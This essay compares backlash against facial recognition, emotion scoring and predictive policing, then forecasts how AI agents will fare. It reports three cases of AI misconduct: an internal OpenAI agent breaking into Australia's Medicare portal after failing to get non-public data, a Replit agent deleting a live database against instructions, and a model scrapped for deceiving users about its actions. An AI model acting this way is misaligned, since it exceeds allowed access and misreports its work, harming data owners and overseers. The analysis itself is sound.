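Facial recognition in New Orleans produced no arrests in nine months, so the benefit need not be real. Police may only need to believe that the next search could identify a murderer. This makes the explanation harder to test. If a buyer's continued use counts as proof that it saw a benefit, nothing could disprove the explanation. Evidence that the buyer expected a benefit has to come from before its decision, as the New Orleans police's statements did. For call centres, there is little such evidence beyond the growth of the software.

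A product may be more likely to survive a backlash if people can check and fix its errors, because critics have a weaker case once the vendor corrects the fault they found. This explanation fits face matching well. It also helps explain the weakness of crime forecasts, because a forecast of a higher burglary risk is not wrong merely because no burglary happens that day. But it does not fit call centres, where workers can seldom prove that software misjudged their tone, which has made the scores harder to challenge. Being impossible to check can therefore protect a product when the buyer, rather than the person it scores, decides whether to keep it.

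A buyer with a good substitute can give up a product more easily, and so should need less pressure to stop using it. HireVue could go on ranking applicants by their words. A police commander without PredPol could use a crime analyst's map, or an officer's knowledge of the district. A detective with a photograph of an unknown suspect has only slower alternatives to a face search, such as showing the picture to witnesses. This explanation fits all three pairs at least partly, and it is close to the factor that Johnson and colleagues call dependencies. But having a substitute doesn't give a buyer a reason to stop. A call centre could switch from analysing voices to analysing transcripts, for example, and most have had no reason to.

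The last explanation is that people complain when they know a system is judging them, and buyers respond to complaints. It accounts for why England's exam grades lasted four days, and awareness may have contributed in HireVue's case, since applicants knew they were on camera. The police tools are evidence against this explanation. The Markup reports that defence lawyers do not learn when crime prediction software has led to charges, and suspects whom police identify with facial recognition often never find out either, yet police gave up only one of the two tools. Awareness probably affects how quickly a dispute ends more than its result.

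### The explanations side by side

| Explanation | Emotion recognition | Facial recognition | Predictive scoring | Strongest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific critique | Fits interviews, not call centres | Partly: it led to better software | Partly | Courts kept COMPAS despite years of criticism |
| Litigation | Fails for interviews | Mostly led to rules | Fits welfare, not policing | Police kept facial recognition after losing in South Wales and settling in Detroit |
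| Public opinion | Partly | Fits police use | Mostly fails | Employers kept CV screening, which most Americans opposed |
| Regulation | Fails for interviews | Partly: some bans lasted | Fails for policing | HireVue acted almost five years before the EU ban |
| Visible benefit to the buyer | Fits interviews; unclear for call centres | Fits, if belief is enough | Fits policing, not welfare | Australia ended Robodebt although it raised money |
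| Errors can be checked and fixed | Fits interviews, not call centres | Fits | Partly | Call centres still score moods that nobody can check |
| A substitute exists | Fits interviews | Fits | Fits policing and exam grades | Courts kept COMPAS although a formula with two factors did as well |
| Subjects know they are judged | Fits interviews | Fails | Fits exam grades, not policing | Live cameras spread in London in full public view |

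No single explanation fits all three markets. Visible benefit comes closest to explaining the police market. Its largest gap is the welfare systems whose mistakes brought in money, which litigation explains.

### The combination that fits best

The best fit combines how much the buyer would lose by stopping with what the critics' complaint would require. It has three parts:

- A buyer that sees little benefit, or has an acceptable substitute, gives up a use when something prompts a decision, such as a complaint, a budget cut or a new police chief.
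- A buyer that values the use accepts rules instead, if new procedures or better software can answer the complaint.
- If the buyer profits from the errors, or the complaint concerns something the system cannot work without, the use ends only when a court, a regulator or intense public pressure forces the issue.

Crime prediction and face scoring in interviews fit the first part. So do the big technology companies' retreats from police work in June 2020, since each company had little police business to lose. Police facial recognition in South Wales and Detroit fits the second part, as does COMPAS, which stayed in use with written warnings. Robodebt and Clearview's loss of its private customers under Illinois law fit the third.

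Call centres are harder to classify. Their managers seem to value the scores, but they can't use rules or better software to find out whether a worker was really annoyed. Under the combined explanation, these products survive mainly because the pressure on them is weak, at least outside the EU. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority made Budapest Bank stop analysing emotions, which suggests that a regulator can end the practice when it acts.

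Milwaukee is evidence against the combined explanation. Its police department was interested in facial recognition but banned it after residents objected. Local protest can evidently stop a buyer from adopting a tool it wants, at least before the buyer depends on it.

### How much three markets can prove

Three markets provide very little evidence for choosing among eight explanations. Suppose each market either retreats or survives, and someone proposes an irrelevant yes-or-no trait as the cause. If the trait is as likely to be present as absent in each market, it will match all three outcomes by luck one time in eight. With eight such traits, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is:

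1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%

Splitting the markets into the six uses in the three pairs would reduce that to about 12% if the uses were independent, but they aren't. The same protests affected several of them in 2020, some companies sold both face matching and emotion labels, and researchers and campaigners borrowed arguments from one another. Combining explanations also gives a theory more ways to fit by luck, and the combination proposed here was built after the outcomes were known.

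The parts of the combined explanation are therefore not equally well supported. Good evidence from many separate buyers supports the claim that police departments dropped crime forecasts because they saw little benefit. The claim that fixable errors protected facial recognition is weaker because it rests largely on one technology. The explanation for call centres is mostly conjecture, because nobody has published a comparison between centres that kept the software and similar ones that dropped it.

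A better test would use cases that nobody has yet counted. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) reports that one workshop speaker, Bueermann, expected that AI forecasts of where crime will happen could become an integral part of police software. Forecasts included in software the police already pay for would cost almost nothing to keep. If the combined explanation is right, they should last longer than PredPol did, even if they prevent no more crime. If departments switch them off within a few years without a protest, lawsuit or ban, the explanation is incomplete.

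## AI agents and what the record predicts for them, 2025 to 2026

AI agents are a harder test of the explanation than the three earlier markets, because an explanation is easy to fit once outcomes are known. Companies only began selling agents to the general public in 2025, and nobody knows yet which uses will last. Agents also differ from the earlier products in ways that could make the comparison fail.

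### How an agent differs from a score

A risk score or a face match has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an AI agent takes the action itself. A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, such as finding a dentist who is free on Thursday. A language model proposes a step, such as a web search, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the model needs the person's input. An agent can normally use only the accounts and tools that somebody has connected, so one with access to a calendar can do much less damage than one with access to email and a bank card.

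The journalist Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, tested one of OpenAI's Dots agents in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the agent helped fill in a document for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. It also turned down a request for a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule.

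Mistakes can add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, it succeeds at a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 50-step task 61% of the time. Real agents do better because they can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they cannot take back an email or, in many cases, a payment. Many agents therefore ask the user to approve irreversible steps, so if a 50-step task has three of them, the user checks only those three.

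The list of actions an agent may take without approval works like the threshold in facial recognition. An agent's owner can require more approvals to prevent more mistakes, but the agent then saves less time.

### Three uses of agents

A personal agent works for the person who chose it, while a deciding agent works for an organisation and judges other people, for example by reading job applications and sending rejections. Either kind can also affect people who neither chose it nor asked for its judgement, such as the recipient of an email it wrote or the owner of a website it visits.

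The same AI agent can do tasks that put different people at risk. A manager at a letting agency might ask an agent to book her a dentist appointment, rank ten people who want to rent a flat, and email their former landlords for references. If the agent books the wrong day, the manager suffers. If it ranks the applicants badly, one of them loses a home without knowing why. If it sends a landlord confidential details about the wrong tenant, it harms people who have never dealt with the agency. A regulator could ban the ranking and allow the other two tasks, but the vendor would be selling the same software for all three.

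### Millions of people have tried one

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it a personal agent "built for everyone". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. That is roughly one adult in thirty.

Accounts are free, so 10 million sign-ups are weak evidence of regular use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave investors more informative figures in October, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). About a quarter of the people who set up Muse were using it daily, and many also connected it to their email or calendar. Among active users who bought things through it, more than a quarter averaged over $200 per purchase. Zuckerberg took this as a sign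 that people trusted Muse's security, but they may also have simply wanted the convenience, as people do when they reuse a password.

OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without being prompted each time, within the accounts the user has connected. OpenAI launched them on 29 September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them on 2 December to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots also became available in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

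Agents could still disappear for reasons unrelated to backlash. In November 2026 an OpenAI manager described the work Dots do as "compute-heavy", and the company has since begun sending tasks to cheaper models. If a vendor dropped its agent because computing cost too much, that would resemble a police department dropping software after a budget cut.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys give very different figures for how many people would let AI agents spend money. In MediaPost's *Study* (2026), an August report on research by the marketing agency Croud, 69% of Americans were open to AI buying things for them. Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (2026) says the consultancy Accenture found that only one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval. Both figures could be right, since people can be open to AI buying things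 for them and still want to approve each purchase. Both companies sell services connected with AI.

The largest of these surveys polled 7,675 American adults in June 2026, before Muse existed. Rijo (2026) reports in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* that 8% were using agents, 18% thought them a good idea and 41% were unsure. The 40% in the title counts anyone who picked at least one task from a list, and no more than 12% picked any single task. Restaurant bookings were the most popular, followed by groceries at 11%. Only 6% would let an agent teach their children, and 5% would let one buy a car. Channel V Media, the public relations firm behind the survey, helps brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if clients expect agents to do the shopping.

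The share of people who would use an AI agent for at least one task can be very misleading. If a survey offered ten tasks and a different 5% of people chose each one, that share would be 50%, even though 95% turned down each task.

Having AI send messages is no more popular than having it shop. For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,082 Americans from 1 to 5 April, asking each about a random selection of tasks. Of those asked about having AI write an email to someone, 20% had done it, 23% would consider it and 52% would not. An agent that also sent the email would presumably put off more people.

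People are even warier of letting AI make decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but they were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. A CBS News poll analysis of what AI should do instead of people found Americans comfortable with AI proofreading and searching, but less comfortable with it handling their finances, doing their taxes or diagnosing illness.

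The newest and most detailed study, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to rate 45 possible uses of agents across nine areas of life. Each person rated one use in each area, so each use got about 58 ratings, too few to rank the uses reliably. People favoured more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they thought it would take away something fulfilling. In their own words, many said they wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final authority.

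This suggests that acceptance may grow with use. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) similarly finds that consumers hand over control gradually and that people with more AI experience are ready to do so sooner. But neither finding shows that experience causes trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to try it.

### Concern and use have grown together

Opinion about AI as a whole is more hostile. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet use rose over the same years. A February 2026 Pew survey found that 49% of adults used chatbots while 40% expected AI to harm society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In a March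 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 76% trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, but the share who said they had never used AI had fallen from 33% to 27% in a year.

These figures make polls a poor guide to whether people will use agents, but polls may be a better guide to which laws voters would support. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, before the US midterm elections in November. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

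When asked which party they trusted to handle AI better, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. A politician of either party could therefore campaign for controls on AI without offending most supporters. But the questions were about AI in general, and a voter worried about jobs or data centres may still be happy with an agent that books restaurants.

### The Medicare breach

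The most serious public dispute over an agent so far involved an internal OpenAI agent, not a product on sale. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, while researching medical spending, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

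Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
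| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cyber security officials learn of the breach |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in three months after it happened. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the company apologised, the government has since made the data public, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

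On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that break security rules, refuse independent tests of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One was to consider changes to criminal law, possibly including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Under such an offence, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the harm.

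The government acted quickly on an incident whose direct effects Albanese called minor. Its announcement came two months after OpenAI's email, whereas Robodebt's claimants waited almost three years between the first wave of criticism and the end of averaging. Services Australia sent the debts under Robodebt but was the victim in the later incident, and the government, as a third party with the power to write laws, did not need a test case.

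The breach was probably not the only cause. Ministers were already preparing national AI standards, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) links the incident to existing arguments over data centres and relations with the United States. The timing and the stated reasons suggest that the breach led to the regulator and the review, but that some legislation was coming anyway. The planned rules put conditions on developers and do not ban anyone from using an agent.

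### Shops and shopping agents

Some businesses have begun to resist AI agents that visit their websites. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a browser whose agent could shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a human visitor. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same rights as the customer it works for.

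Amazon blocks outside AI shopping agents, other retailers allow them to different degrees, and shoppers are pressing for access, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A retailer that earns money from advertising has good reason to object to agents that ignore ads. Amazon's complaint is therefore about who controls the sale as well as security, and is closer to an ordinary commercial dispute than to the campaigns against facial recognition.

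So far, most resistance with practical effects has come from a government and a large retailer. Users have also complained, but they can cancel. Applicants and claimants have mostly sued over older scoring software, such as Workday's.

### Applying the comparison to each use

| Explanation | Personal agents | Deciding agents | Effects on third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific critique | Minor, because users see many mistakes themselves | May lead to warnings and tests, as with COMPAS | Useful when researchers can reproduce a break-in |
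| Litigation | Mostly over refunds and broken promises | Likely to produce rules on notice and review | Can shut agents out of particular sites |
| Public opinion | Favours use with a human's final approval | Hostile, but weak while few applicants notice | Could turn quickly after a bad incident |
| Regulation | Consumer protection | Human review, as California now requires for dismissals | Duties to report incidents |
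| Visible benefit to the buyer | Strong if the agent saves time | Strong, because it saves staff costs | The user benefits and somebody else bears the risk |
| Errors can be checked and fixed | Often | Seldom by the applicant | Only if records show which agent acted |
| A substitute exists | People can do the task themselves | Staff, or an ordinary score | An official connection to the website, where one exists |
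| Subjects know they are judged | Yes, in the sense that they chose the agent | Often not | Often not |

The rows on benefit and on checking errors favour personal agents most clearly. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin publicised the mistake immediately, and Replit's chief executive promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. Lemkin, who had paid for the agent, discovered the mistake and could prove it, and Replit had something definite to fix. This case resembles the dispute over face matching far more than the one over emotion scores.

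Agents that make decisions about people are in a less favourable position. When an employer uses one to screen job applications, the employer saves money on every application it does not read, while a rejected applicant sees only the refusal. The record of the welfare systems suggests that such a use will continue until a court or regulator intervenes, and the record of facial recognition suggests that the intervention will usually add conditions.

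The conditions may be weak in practice. A law that requires a person to review each refusal does little if the reviewer has 30 seconds and the agent has already written a convincing explanation. Such an explanation could persuade a tired reviewer more easily than a score of 324, which gives no reasons.

Personal agents have a version of the same conflict. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a share of the sales made through it. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than Meta's apps. Suppose the share is 5%, and Muse buys a $200 chair when a $150 one would have suited the customer better. Meta earns $10 instead of $7.50. The customer will probably never compare the two chairs, so Meta profits from an error that the customer cannot easily see. If critics showed that this happened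 regularly, Meta would have less reason to fix it than Replit had to protect databases.

### Where the comparison may fail

In most of the earlier disputes, the buyer and the subject were different people, whereas a personal agent's user is both. The closest precedents are phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face and drowsiness alarms in private cars, which spread with little protest. But each of those products performs one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about software that reads its owner's email. The record from police departments and welfare agencies may therefore be a reasonably good guide to the future of deciding agents but almost no guide to that of personal agents.

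Removing one use from an agent is also difficult because the same model can serve many uses. HireVue and Microsoft could each drop one feature and keep the rest, but an agent has no separate component for screening tenants that a vendor could remove. The agent can refuse such requests, but users can reword them. A vendor under pressure may find it easier to restrict who can use the agent or what permissions it has than which tasks it performs.

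Bad news about one use of a shared model also spreads to its other uses. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. The company launched Dots the next day, and its executives had to reassure people that Dots ran on a different model, although hardly anyone had used Dots and nobody had complained about them. By contrast, PredPol's failures did not make buyers doubt timetabling software.

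Harm from agents can also be hard to trace. The portal's owner did not notice the Medicare breach, and OpenAI learned of it only because it kept records of its agents' runs and searched them weeks later. If thousands of people had been running agents from different companies on their own computers, there might have been no single set of records to search.

Scale makes the problem worse. Zuckerberg's figures imply about 2.5 million daily users of Muse. If each user's agent took four actions a day that affected somebody else, and one in 100,000 of those actions did serious harm, there would be 100 serious cases every day. A typical user's agent would cause one about every 68 years. Users could honestly report that their agents were safe while strangers were harmed daily, and the strangers might not know that an agent was involved.

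Harm that cannot be traced to its source could either prevent a backlash against AI agents or cause one. Victims who cannot identify the cause cannot organise, as happened with people flagged by secret scores. But they might also blame agents for harm that humans did.

### The case for wide acceptance

Polls show that people have grown more worried about AI tools for five years, but they have kept adopting them. Agents offer a clearer benefit to the people they affect than any of the earlier products did. Vendors can also address the most common objection, loss of control, by adding an approval step, without giving up the product. Surveys suggest that many people would accept an agent on those terms.

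The breach in Australia did little visible damage to demand. Muse passed 10 million accounts after the news broke, and OpenAI expanded Dots to more customers and countries. But this was a mild test of demand, because Muse belongs to another company and the breach involved an agent that no customer could buy. A theft from users' own bank accounts would be a much harder test.

Familiarity may also help. Rail passengers and shoppers got used to ticket machines and self-checkouts, though some still dislike them. In the British experiment on police algorithms, people who read about one successful algorithm became more willing to accept others. A useful agent may have a similar effect, since its owner sees small successes every week.

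### The case for a broad backlash

Few people encountered PredPol, and most had no strong view of facial recognition. Agents could affect almost everyone, whether as users, applicants or people who receive messages from them. People in both parties are already concerned about AI, and large majorities of both want human control of it. That concern would have more effect on a technology that people notice every day.

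The most worrying precedent for vendors is England's exam grades, which reached every pupil on the same morning. A vendor can likewise change the model behind millions of agents at once. If an update made 1% of 10 million agents send private messages to the wrong people, 100,000 users would have the same complaint on the same day. That might do less harm than a flawed scoring system does over ten years but have a much greater political effect.

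Job losses could add to the anger. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. Someone who loses work to an agent has a stronger grievance than a passer-by whose face a camera scanned. Unions also already have the lawyers and members that campaigners against crime prediction lacked.

Wide personal use of agents, with bitter disputes over particular uses, seems more likely than a general rejection. Users who depend on their agents will resist losing them, and legislators can address most complaints by setting conditions on how agents are used. The chance of a general backlash depends mainly on whether a single failure harms very many people at once, and the history of three slower markets gives no basis for predicting that.

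### Predictions that could turn out wrong

| Prediction, to the end of 2028 | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agents keep spreading although most people remain worried about AI | Channel V Media's tracker finds fewer American adults using agents than the 8% of June 2026 | High |
| Agents that judge applicants, tenants or claimants meet more resistance than personal assistants | American states pass more laws restricting personal assistants than laws restricting automated decisions about people | Fairly high |
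| Governments answer break-ins by agents with reporting duties and penalties | Australia's planned law forbids the sale of general-purpose agents to the public | Fairly high |
| Most organisations keep their deciding agents and add human review | Most large employers or insurers that adopted such agents return the decisions to staff | Moderate |
| After a serious incident, the vendor of a personal agent removes a permission and keeps the product | Meta or OpenAI withdraws its agent because of an incident and does not restore it within a year | Moderate |
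| More people let agents spend money without approval | Accenture repeats its question and still finds one person in ten or fewer | Moderate |
| A failure that harms many people on one day causes a faster retreat than a larger harm spread over months | A mass failure changes nothing within a month, while scattered complaints end a comparable product sooner | Low |

Laws are a better measure than protests of resistance to AI agents that make decisions about people, because applicants who do not know about an agent will not protest against it. But a state might pass a law against automated hiring decisions because a union lobbied for it, even if few applicants cared, so laws are still an imperfect measure.

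The prediction about human review depends on organisations finding the agents useful. If the agents prove expensive or unreliable, employers may quietly abandon them, as small police departments did with crime forecasts, and the prediction would fail without any backlash.
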